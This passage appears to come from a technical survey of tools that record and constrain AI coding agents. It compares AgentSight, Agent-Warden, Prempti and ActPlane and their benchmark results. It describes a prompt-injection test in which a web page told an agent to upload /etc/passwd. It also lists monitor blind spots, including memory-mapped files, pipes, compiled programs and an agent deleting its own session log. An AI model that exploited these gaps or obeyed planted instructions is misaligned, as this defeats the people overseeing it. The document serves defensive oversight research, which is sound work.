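A newer tool, *AgentLoupe* (2026), moves part of the linking into the kernel, where it labels model messages and system calls with a chain identifier as it records them. It recognises prompts and replies by keywords near the start of each message, so the labelling could break if a provider changed its message format.

After joining the events, AgentSight passes the trace to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written assessment and a confidence score. The agent doesn't wait for the result, so the assessment may arrive after the damage is done. The trace can also contain text from web pages, so an instruction planted to mislead the agent may also reach the analyst model. Zheng and colleagues don't report testing for this. grith's supervisor avoids the risk of planted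 instructions misleading an analyst model because it doesn't use a language model.

### A planted instruction in a build

To test AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to clone and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read `/etc/passwd` and send the contents to a collection server. The command looked like a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the first page request to the final upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

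The reduction from 521 to 37 makes the trace easier to read, but it doesn't measure accuracy. One staged attack also doesn't show how often the second model would raise a false alarm, because Zheng and colleagues report no harmless builds for comparison. Many real builds download files and contact several servers, which could trigger false alarms.

The test does show why recording the model traffic is useful. When the agent reads a web page, the page goes to the model in the next request, so the recording contains the planted instruction itself. A recording like this could have helped explain the Codex session in which grith's supervisor logged a search of the home directory.

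AgentSight can also help with problems unrelated to security. In another case, it recorded an agent that kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. In a third, it recorded six Claude Code subagents working on one repository, and the trace showed that some had to wait for others to release locked files. That trace still contained 3,153 events after merging.

### An average overhead of 2.9%

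Zheng and colleagues ran three tasks with Claude Code 1.0.62, three times each with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The abstract gives the overhead as less than 3%, which is true of the average but not of two of the three tasks. Compilation slowed down least, although it probably produced the most system events. A likely reason is that the other two tasks depend more on the model's reply time, which varies from run to run. With three runs per task and no published spread, a difference of one second in 23 may have little to do with AgentSight. The tool's current documentation describes the result as less than 3% "CPU overhead", but the experiment measured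 elapsed time.

### Encryption code built into the agent

Zheng and colleagues chose these recording points because the interfaces to the kernel and the network change much more slowly than agent software does. That is true of system calls, but encryption libraries have been less dependable. *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), from AgentSight's developers at eunomia-dev, explains that by February 2026 the tool's standard probe recorded nothing from Claude Code 2.1.39.

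Claude Code had become a single 213 MB program with a built-in copy of BoringSSL, Google's variant of OpenSSL. The build had also removed the function names, so the probe could not look up `SSL_write`. The developers analysed the program file with Claude Code's help and found that it ran on Bun, a JavaScript runtime. Bun's makers publish a version that keeps the function names, so the developers copied the opening bytes of three encryption functions from it and searched for them in Claude Code. The bytes for `SSL_read` matched in one place. Those for `SSL_write` matched in 13, and the developers picked the match 3,232 bytes after `SSL_read`, the same distance as in Bun's version.

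AgentSight now runs this search itself. However, the patterns come from one build of Bun and might not match a later build with different machine code. The log would then contain system events but no prompts or replies.

#### A gap that came from timing

With the probe working, the developers recorded 60 seconds of traffic and found telemetry but no requests to the model, because nobody had submitted a new message during the capture. They wrongly concluded that Claude Code must encrypt its conversations by a separate route, and they traced a long list of functions to find it. When they started the probe first and then gave Claude Code more work, they recorded 12 requests to the model along with the replies. Anyone who attaches a probe to a running session can make the same mistake and think traffic is hidden when it was sent before the probe started.

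Of the 3,088 events in that capture, 103 came from another Claude Code process on the machine. A uprobe applies to a program file, so it records every session that runs that file unless the investigator restricts it to one process. An investigator can then mix up two sessions, as grith's first script did.

Claude Code sends the whole conversation with each request, so requests grow as a session gets longer. The probe's buffer holds 512 KB, and eunomia-dev warns that the probe may cut off large requests.

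#### What the current version covers

According to the documentation for version 1.0.29 of eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the tool now finds the encryption code built into Claude Code and into programs that run on Node.js, including Gemini CLI. A user attaching it to a Claude Code session that is already running must specify the program file. The probes need administrator rights, but the agent still runs as the ordinary user.

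AgentSight cannot read Cursor's traffic this way because Cursor's encryption code is in a part of the program without function names, and its messages are in a binary format that AgentSight doesn't interpret. For Cursor, and for agents on macOS and Windows generally, AgentSight relies on the session files that the agents save. A report based on these files is useful for reviewing a session, but it repeats the agent's own transcript and adds little about operations the transcript doesn't show.

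It is less certain that AgentSight can record Codex's prompts and replies. eunomia-bpf names Codex among the agents that AgentSight works with, but the list of agents that need no special setup includes it only under "any command". Codex is written mostly in Rust, and many Rust programs encrypt their traffic with the rustls library. OpenSSL encrypts and sends text within one function call, so a probe can easily match the text to its connection. Sivko (2026) notes in *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* that this simple approach doesn't work for rustls. Users who record Codex should therefore check that AgentSight can log its prompts and replies before concluding anything from missing ones.

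Where the capture does work, the log needs protection. The recorded traffic from Claude Code included the header with its login token, so anyone who can read the log may be able to use the account.

### Marks that follow a file

AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree, but an agent's influence can continue there. It may write a file that another program, with no connection to the agent, reads an hour later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow such chains by putting a mark on the agent's process and passing it on by four rules:

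- A new process inherits the mark of its parent.
- A marked process marks every regular file that it writes to.
- A marked file marks every process that reads it.
- A marked process marks its parent when it exits.

Each rule describes an event with a source *u* and a target *v*. If *M* is the set of marked processes and files, the event changes it as follows:

*M* becomes *M* ∪ {*v*} if *u* ∈ *M*, and otherwise stays the same.

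Cui and colleagues write this as a matrix equation, τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ C⁽ᵗ⁾). τ is a row of 1s and 0s that shows what has a mark, and C contains a single 1, in the row of *u* and the column of *v*. The symbol ⊗ stands for matrix multiplication with true and false values, and ∨ for "or". The software updates one mark per event instead of multiplying matrices, and sends the event to a separate program that draws the graph.

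#### The example by hand

In the main experiment, an agent started a script that wrote a file and had it renamed. A monitoring script, which the agent had not started, later read that file.

| Event | Source → target | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Recording begins | None | The agent |
| The agent starts `agent_task.sh` | Agent → script | `agent_task.sh` |
| The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | Script → file | The file |
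| The script starts `mv` | Script → `mv` | `mv` |
| `mv` renames the file to `target_cpuinfo` | None | Nothing; the file keeps its mark |
| `mv` exits | `mv` → script | Nothing; the script already has a mark |
| `file_monitor.sh` starts `cat` | Monitor → `cat` | Nothing; the monitor has no mark |
| `cat` reads `target_cpuinfo` | File → `cat` | `cat` |
| `cat` exits | `cat` → monitor | `file_monitor.sh` |

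The mark survives the renaming because Agent-Warden attaches it to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, rather than to the file's name. `cat` then receives the mark, although none of its ancestor processes had one. In a longer recording, a background process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still made the connection.

*AgentSpy* (2026) records much the same system calls but builds a graph that links every command, file and host to one central point representing the whole run. This makes it easy to compare two runs of the same task, but the graph does not link a file to the process that read it.

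#### The same events in Langfuse

Cui and colleagues also recorded the workload with Langfuse, which collects records that an application's developers have programmed it to send. Langfuse recorded the instrumented parts of the agent but not the monitoring script or its `cat` process, so its trace ended before the file was read.

The result follows from where the two tools record. Nobody had added Langfuse to the monitoring script, and a renamed file doesn't carry Langfuse's trace identifier to the next program. Cui and colleagues say this and add that Langfuse can connect programs that do pass on the identifier. Langfuse also records prompts and model calls, which Agent-Warden does not.

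AgentSight would have been a closer comparison, but Cui and colleagues compared it only by its published design, without running it. Based on that design, its filter would have dropped the read by `cat`, because `cat` was outside the agent's process tree.

#### How far the marks spread

By the end of the example, `file_monitor.sh` has a mark, and no rule removes a mark from a running process. If the script runs all day, every file it writes from then on counts as influenced by the agent, whatever the file contains.

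The marks can also spread to a person's activity. If a developer uses `cat` to look at a file that the agent edited, `cat` gets a mark from the file and passes it to the developer's shell when it exits. Every command the developer then types in that terminal inherits the mark, and so does every file those commands write. After a day of normal work, much of the developer's own activity could be linked to the agent.

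Cui and colleagues chose the exit rule to keep short-lived helper processes in the chain, and they acknowledge that it can link a parent that never used its child's output. They also note that if the original parent has exited, the mark may pass to a process such as `systemd`, which starts most of the services on many Linux machines. Under the inheritance rule, every service that `systemd` started afterwards would also be marked.

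The experiment by Cui and colleagues could not show how serious this is, because it used a fixed script and did not count how many unrelated processes would receive a mark on a developer's machine in ordinary use. It checked whether the expected links appeared, which they did in all 30 runs for each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two types of processor. Those 120 runs are good evidence that the software applies its rules consistently.

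#### How the marks get lost

Agent-Warden keeps its marks in memory. A restart deletes them all, and a severe shortage of memory can force the kernel to discard its in-memory record of a file, along with the mark. The file stays on the disk, so a program that reads it later may appear to have no connection to the agent. Cui and colleagues suggest that a later version could save the marks with the files, though this would make it somewhat slower.

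Other chains break because the rules cover only ordinary reads and writes. A program that maps a file into its memory gets no mark. Agent-Warden also doesn't record operations that go through io_uring, or data that passes between programs through pipes, sockets or shared memory. None of the four rules explicitly covers a compiled program that the agent built and someone else starts later, because starting a program is a different operation from reading its file.

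Agent-Warden also doesn't record network connections. It could show that a marked process had read a key file, but not that the process had then contacted a server. AgentSight records connections, so the two tools would complement each other in an investigation of data theft.

#### Two ways to store a mark

One version of Agent-Warden keeps a table of process numbers. Linux reuses these numbers, so the tool must delete each entry promptly, or a new process could get an old one's mark. The other version needs a newer kernel. It attaches the mark to the kernel's own record of the process, which the kernel deletes when the process ends.

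On an x86-64 machine, the average slowdown was 0.2% with the table and 1.1% with the kernel's records, though individual measurements varied by more than these averages. On a slower ARM64 machine, it was 3.5% with either. The test ran 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files. A real session spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the slowdown would probably be smaller. Cui and colleagues ran both versions on Linux 6.8 and did not test the table on the older kernels it is meant for.

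### Which parts of an audit the tools supply

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. Its survey of existing work includes neither AgentSight nor Agent-Warden, but their published designs can be compared with the five conditions.

| Condition | Auditor's question | AgentSight | Agent-Warden |
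|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Model calls, program starts, file and network activity | Successful process and file operations |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Prompts, replies and repeated attempts, but no direct record of approvals | No prompts, approvals or failed attempts |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | For some rules | For some rules about files |
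| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | From the prompt to local processes | From the agent to later readers of its files |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | No protection described | No protection described |

Agent-Warden is designed to ignore failed operations because a refused read transfers no data. But auditors often need to know about refusals. If an agent tried to open a key file three times and then succeeded another way, the graph would include only the successful attempt.

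#### Rules that the record cannot settle

Nian and colleagues judge whether an agent complied with a rule, violated it, or can't be judged either way from the record. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, it is impossible to determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

AgentSight alone cannot verify compliance with a rule that a user must approve every shell command. Its recording would probably show a refused command, because the harness reports the refusal to the model in the next request. However, an approved command looks the same as one that the harness allowed automatically, even though AgentSight can record every process that the command started. To tell them apart, an auditor would also need the permission events in Claude Code's telemetry.

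Agent-Warden can sometimes show that a rule was broken without being able to confirm that it was followed. Suppose an organisation forbids programs outside a project to read files that the agent wrote. A recorded read of such a file by an outside program shows a violation. If the graph contains no such read, the organisation still cannot conclude that every program complied, because a program may have mapped the file into memory or the file may have lost its mark.

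#### Influence and justification

Neither AgentSight nor Agent-Warden recovers the intent behind a command. Agent-Warden records no text. AgentSight records the user's prompt and the model's reply, which is much more than endpoint telemetry offers, but a harmful command can follow from either a bad request or a planted instruction. The second model can judge which it was only by interpreting the trace.

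*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines execution provenance as a graph of everything that went into an agent's run and how the parts relate. It distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. The hidden instruction in AgentSight's test influenced the upload of `/etc/passwd`, but nothing in the user's request to build a C project justified it. A link in either tool's graph is at most evidence of influence, so someone has to read the request to judge whether the action was justified.

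#### Records that the agent could delete

An audit also depends on whether anyone could have changed the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none; a log that accepts only new entries; entries linked by cryptographic hashes, so that a change to one invalidates the next; and digitally signed entries, which an outsider can check. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed report any protection against tampering. Their survey grew from 15 starting papers and is not exhaustive, but these two tools are consistent with its finding.

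AgentSight collects events from the kernel, where an agent without administrator rights can't change them. By default, though, it saves them to a database file in the current folder, which for a coding agent is normally the project folder. On Linux, a user who can write to an ordinary folder can usually delete the files in it, even files owned by the administrator. An agent running as that user could therefore delete the record of its own session, including the entry for the deletion.

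An administrator can prevent this by saving the database where the agent's user cannot write, or by sending events to another machine as they occur. Signing the events would also make later changes detectable. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay is small for a tool call, but a single test run can open thousands of files, so a tool that records system events would have to sign them in batches. A signature also covers only what the tool recorded, so it would not reveal that a probe had started late or that a file had lost its mark.

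## Rules applied to tool calls and rules applied to system events

AgentSight and Agent-Warden record what an agent's processes do but don't stop any of it. The violations that a rule-enforcing tool can detect depend on where it checks actions between the model and the kernel. Prempti, which the Falco project released in May 2026, checks each tool call before the harness carries it out. ActPlane, released in June 2026 by a team that includes some of AgentSight's developers, checks the system events that follow.

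### Prempti checks the declared call

Claude Code can run a hook before every tool call. Prempti uses this hook to send the call to Falco, the detection tool behind Sysdig's rules, as Grasso explains in *Introducing Prempti*. Falco checks the call against its rules and decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. A denied call never starts, and the agent receives the reason. In monitor mode, Falco logs the same results but lets every call proceed. Grasso recommends running a few sessions in this mode to adjust the rules before turning on blocking.

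Each rule sets a condition on fields such as the tool's name, the command, the file path or the working directory. Grasso's example denies any Bash call whose command contains `| sh`, `| bash` or `| zsh`, because attackers often download a script and pass it straight to a shell. The rule matches text, so it would also deny `cat release.tar | sha256sum`, a harmless checksum command that contains `| sh`. A longer version published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, has the same problem.

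This point is convenient for a check because the hook receives the tool's name and arguments in separate fields and runs before the call changes anything on the machine. The hook also covers calls to MCP servers on other machines, which do not appear in local process events. Prempti needs neither administrator rights nor a kernel component, so it works on macOS and Windows as well as Linux. So far it supports only Claude Code, though the project plans to add Codex.

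Grasso also describes a case the check misses, in which an agent writes a program, compiles it and starts it. Falco receives `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but no information about what the program does. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes the coverage as strongest for structured tools such as Read, Write and Edit, and recommends running Falco with eBPF alongside Prempti on Linux.

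The gap also affects ordinary work. Prempti's default rules deny access to `~/.ssh/`, and Grasso's introductory example is an agent trying to read `known_hosts` in that folder. In grith's March recording, Claude Code's session opened that file four times, probably because git was updating plugins. No tool call requested this, so Prempti would have had nothing to check. Yang and colleagues also found that on Windows a command can change on its way to the shell, and the hook would check the command as the model wrote it.

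Grasso gives no figures for how many violations Prempti catches or how often it interrupts harmless work.

### The rules that projects already have

ActPlane's design starts from the instructions developers write for their agents, usually in files called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 64 popular repositories and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on an agent's actions. The researchers sorted the policies by what a program would have to observe to check them.

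| What a program must observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the system | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| One event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

ActPlane targets the last two groups, which together contain 607 policies, or 45% of the total. Zheng and colleagues leave checks of file contents to linters, which check source code for errors and style. Policies about several events are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

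Few policies are precise enough to enforce as written. For example, "Run all the tests" omits the command that runs them. Of the policies that a program could check, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. ActPlane therefore has an agent read the repository and write the rule. In a trial, Codex translated all 607 policies for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt before they compiled. But a rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing, and such mistakes caused most of the false alarms in the main experiment.

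### How ActPlane enforces a rule across two events

This rule, adapted from one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, stops an agent from committing code in a Go project until the tests have passed:

```
source CODER = exec "claude"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if CODER
    unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.go"
  because "Tests have not passed since the last edit."
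```

The first line puts the label CODER on Claude Code's process. Every process it starts inherits the label, so the rule also covers a `git commit` several levels down the process tree. The condition after `unless` holds from when `go test` ends with exit code 0 until something writes to a Go file.

| Event | Gate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code starts | Closed |
| It edits `parser.go` | Closed |
| `go test` ends with exit code 1 | Closed |
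| It corrects `parser.go`, and `go test` ends with exit code 0 | Open |
| It edits `README.md` | Open |
| It changes a comment in `parser.go` | Closed |
| It runs `release.sh`, which starts `git commit` | Closed, so ActPlane kills the git process |
| `go test` ends with exit code 0 again | Open |
| It runs `release.sh` again | Open, so git makes the commit |

In the seventh step, Prempti would receive a Bash call that contains the script's name but no mention of git. Its published example rules also check one call at a time, but this rule depends on what happened earlier in the session. The exit code shows only that a test command succeeded, so the rule can't check whether the tests covered the change.

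A rule can have one of three effects. `kill` ends the process just after the forbidden operation, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `notify` lets it proceed but informs the agent. According to ActPlane's code documentation, `block` works only if BPF-LSM, a kernel feature that lets eBPF programs refuse operations, is active. In the 607 translated policies, 66% of the clauses used `notify`.

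#### Following data through files

Labels also spread when processes read and write files, much as marks do in Agent-Warden. ActPlane can keep several labels apart because it stores them as bits in a 64-bit number. When information passes from *u* to *v*, the labels *L* change as follows:

*L*(*v*) becomes *L*(*v*) OR *L*(*u*)

Suppose CODER is 01 and a second label, SECRET, is 10. A test process labeled 01 reads a `.env` file labeled 10 and ends up with the label 11. If a rule forbids SECRET data from reaching the network, ActPlane blocks the process from connecting to an outside server.

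The same rule would also stop a test that legitimately sends a key from `.env` to the service it belongs to. If Claude Code's own process read `.env` through its Read tool, that process would acquire the SECRET label, and its next connection to the model's API would also break the rule. A rule can list permitted destinations, but whoever writes it has to think of these cases.

#### Returning the reason to the agent

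When an event matches a rule, the kernel reports the rule's number. A program outside the kernel looks up the text after `because` in that rule and writes it to a file, and a hook in the harness passes the text to the model. ActPlane can therefore kill a process without the harness, but it needs the harness to pass the reason to the model.

The agent can add stricter rules for itself or for agents it starts, but it can't remove or weaken rules loaded before it started. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for these earlier rules. They treat rules the agent writes during a session as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

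ActPlane is harder to install than Prempti. According to its README, ActPlane requires Linux 5.8 or later and administrator rights to load the rules, although the agent then runs as the ordinary user.

### The test with 190 traces

To compare the two layers, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 policies from 15 repositories. For each policy, Codex wrote five traces, which are sequences of realistic coding work. Two complied with the policy but came close to breaking it. The other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through another file that a harmless-looking command runs. The researchers replayed each trace and then gave the agent under test up to five more steps to react to any intervention.

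ActPlane was compared with four alternatives. The first, a prompt filter, uses a language model to approve or refuse each tool call. The second, a tool-pattern system, matches the text of each call against fixed patterns, as Prempti does, though Prempti was not tested. The third, FIDES, tracks the flow of information between tool calls. The fourth is ActPlane's own kernel engine without the explanatory messages.

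| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | False alarms (of 76 compliant traces) | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Tool patterns | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without messages | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would have scored 40%, because it would have handled all 76 compliant traces correctly. The three systems that check tool calls did only slightly better than that. They handled direct violations about as well as ActPlane but detected almost none of the violations inside another file.

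Zheng and colleagues summarise the result as ActPlane resolving 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives. The 3.2 comes from the comparison with ActPlane's own engine without messages. ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three systems that check tool calls.

Even these ratios depend on the choice of traces, since two thirds of the violations were designed to be indirect. The advantage would be smaller for an agent that mostly breaks rules through plain tool calls, and Zheng and colleagues don't measure how often agents do so in practice. The agent under test, the prompt filter and the judge that scored the traces all used the same fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B. With a DeepSeek model in all three roles, ActPlane scored 77.4% and the ranking stayed the same.

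#### Why the messages mattered

The kernel engine detected 88 violations with messages and 86 without them. The agent went on to comply in 97.7% of the detected cases with messages, compared with 31.4% without them. An agent that receives only a generic error, such as the one from grith's supervisor, may not know that it has broken a rule. This could explain Codex's repeated download attempts in Sophos's data.

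The scoring favours messages, however. It counts a violation as resolved only if the agent learned of it and tried to comply, so 59 violations that the engine detected without messages count as failures. That is reasonable for a policy such as "run the tests first", which aims to change what the agent does next. But a block that protects an SSH key does its job even if it confuses the agent.

The messages also explain most of the difference in false alarms. Many rules only notify the agent, so they can't interrupt its work if the notice never arrives. With messages, ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, and in 17 of these the rule was too broad. Ordinary work would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because these traces were designed to stay close to the boundary.

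Most of the missed violations came from rules that were too narrow. When the researchers showed the rule-writing agent the 28 failures and let it revise each rule once, 26 of the traces succeeded. They tested the revised rules on the same traces, so this shows that a team can repair a rule after an incident, but not how well the new rule would handle a different incident.

#### Complete coding tasks

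Zheng and colleagues also ran 21 complete tasks from OctoBench, a coding benchmark, chosen because each included at least one rule ActPlane could enforce. The score for following the user's request rose by 9.9 points, and the score for implementation and testing rose by 9.7. The compliance score, which one would expect to rise most, rose by only 2.8. A Codex agent revised the rules 110 times during the tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from its guidance rather than from kernel enforcement.

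### Unsafe requests in 361 tasks

Each task in OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office and personal-assistant work, is a request to do something unsafe, such as sending credentials to an outsider or wiping a system's configuration. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 of the 361 tasks without ActPlane and in 28 with it, so ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe outcomes. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

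Before each task, a separate agent read the description and wrote rules against the paths, commands and other targets it identified. It produced rules for 303 tasks and found nothing to enforce in the other 58. Its job was unusually easy because the harmful request was in the description. In AgentSight's test, the harmful instruction was on a web page, so a rule-writing agent that had read only the user's request would have had no particular reason to forbid the upload. The 74% is therefore weak evidence about attacks through planted instructions.

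The 28 failures were of three kinds. In some, the harm was a chat message, which has no distinctive effect on the operating system. In others, it was the text inside a file. In the rest, the agent changed something inside a service, for example by uploading a file or altering a database, through a route that ActPlane didn't monitor.

### The cost of checking every event

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with rules loaded but none of them matching. With 32 rules, a replay of 68 tool actions took 1.9% longer, and a build of the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. The build slowed down more because it continuously starts processes and opens files. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%.

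Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 with 100 rules, or 23 times as long. The added time is still small. If a session opened 2,779 files, the number in grith's recording of Claude Code, and opened each one once, the checks would add about 36 milliseconds.

### Which violations each layer can detect

The table shows how the two designs would handle situations like those in the earlier cases, assuming the harness runs on Linux under ActPlane and someone has written a suitable rule.

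| Situation | What Prempti can check | What ActPlane can check |
|---|---|---|
| The Read tool opens `~/.ssh/config` | The request and the path | The opening of the file |
| `npm test` loads `.env` | The command `npm test` | The opening of the file and later connections by the same process |
| A script commits untested code | The command that starts the script | The git process and whether the tests passed first |
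| An MCP server starts when the user trusts a folder | Nothing | The new process and its file and network activity |
| An MCP tool changes a database on another machine | The call and its arguments | At most the connection |
| The agent writes an API key into a source file | Probably the text to be written | The write, but not the text |

The last entry for Prempti is inferred from its default rules, which cover API keys that end up in `.env` files. This suggests that the hook can examine text before a tool writes it. If so, tool-call rules could enforce some of the content policies that ActPlane leaves to linters. An organisation that uses both would also know more about each violation, because the hook records what the agent asked for and the kernel events show what the processes did.

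With either tool, somebody still has to anticipate the behaviour. Prempti would not have detected Claude Code's scan of environ files, because no tool call requested it. ActPlane could probably have refused every attempt, but before grith published its recording, few administrators would have had reason to write a rule against it.
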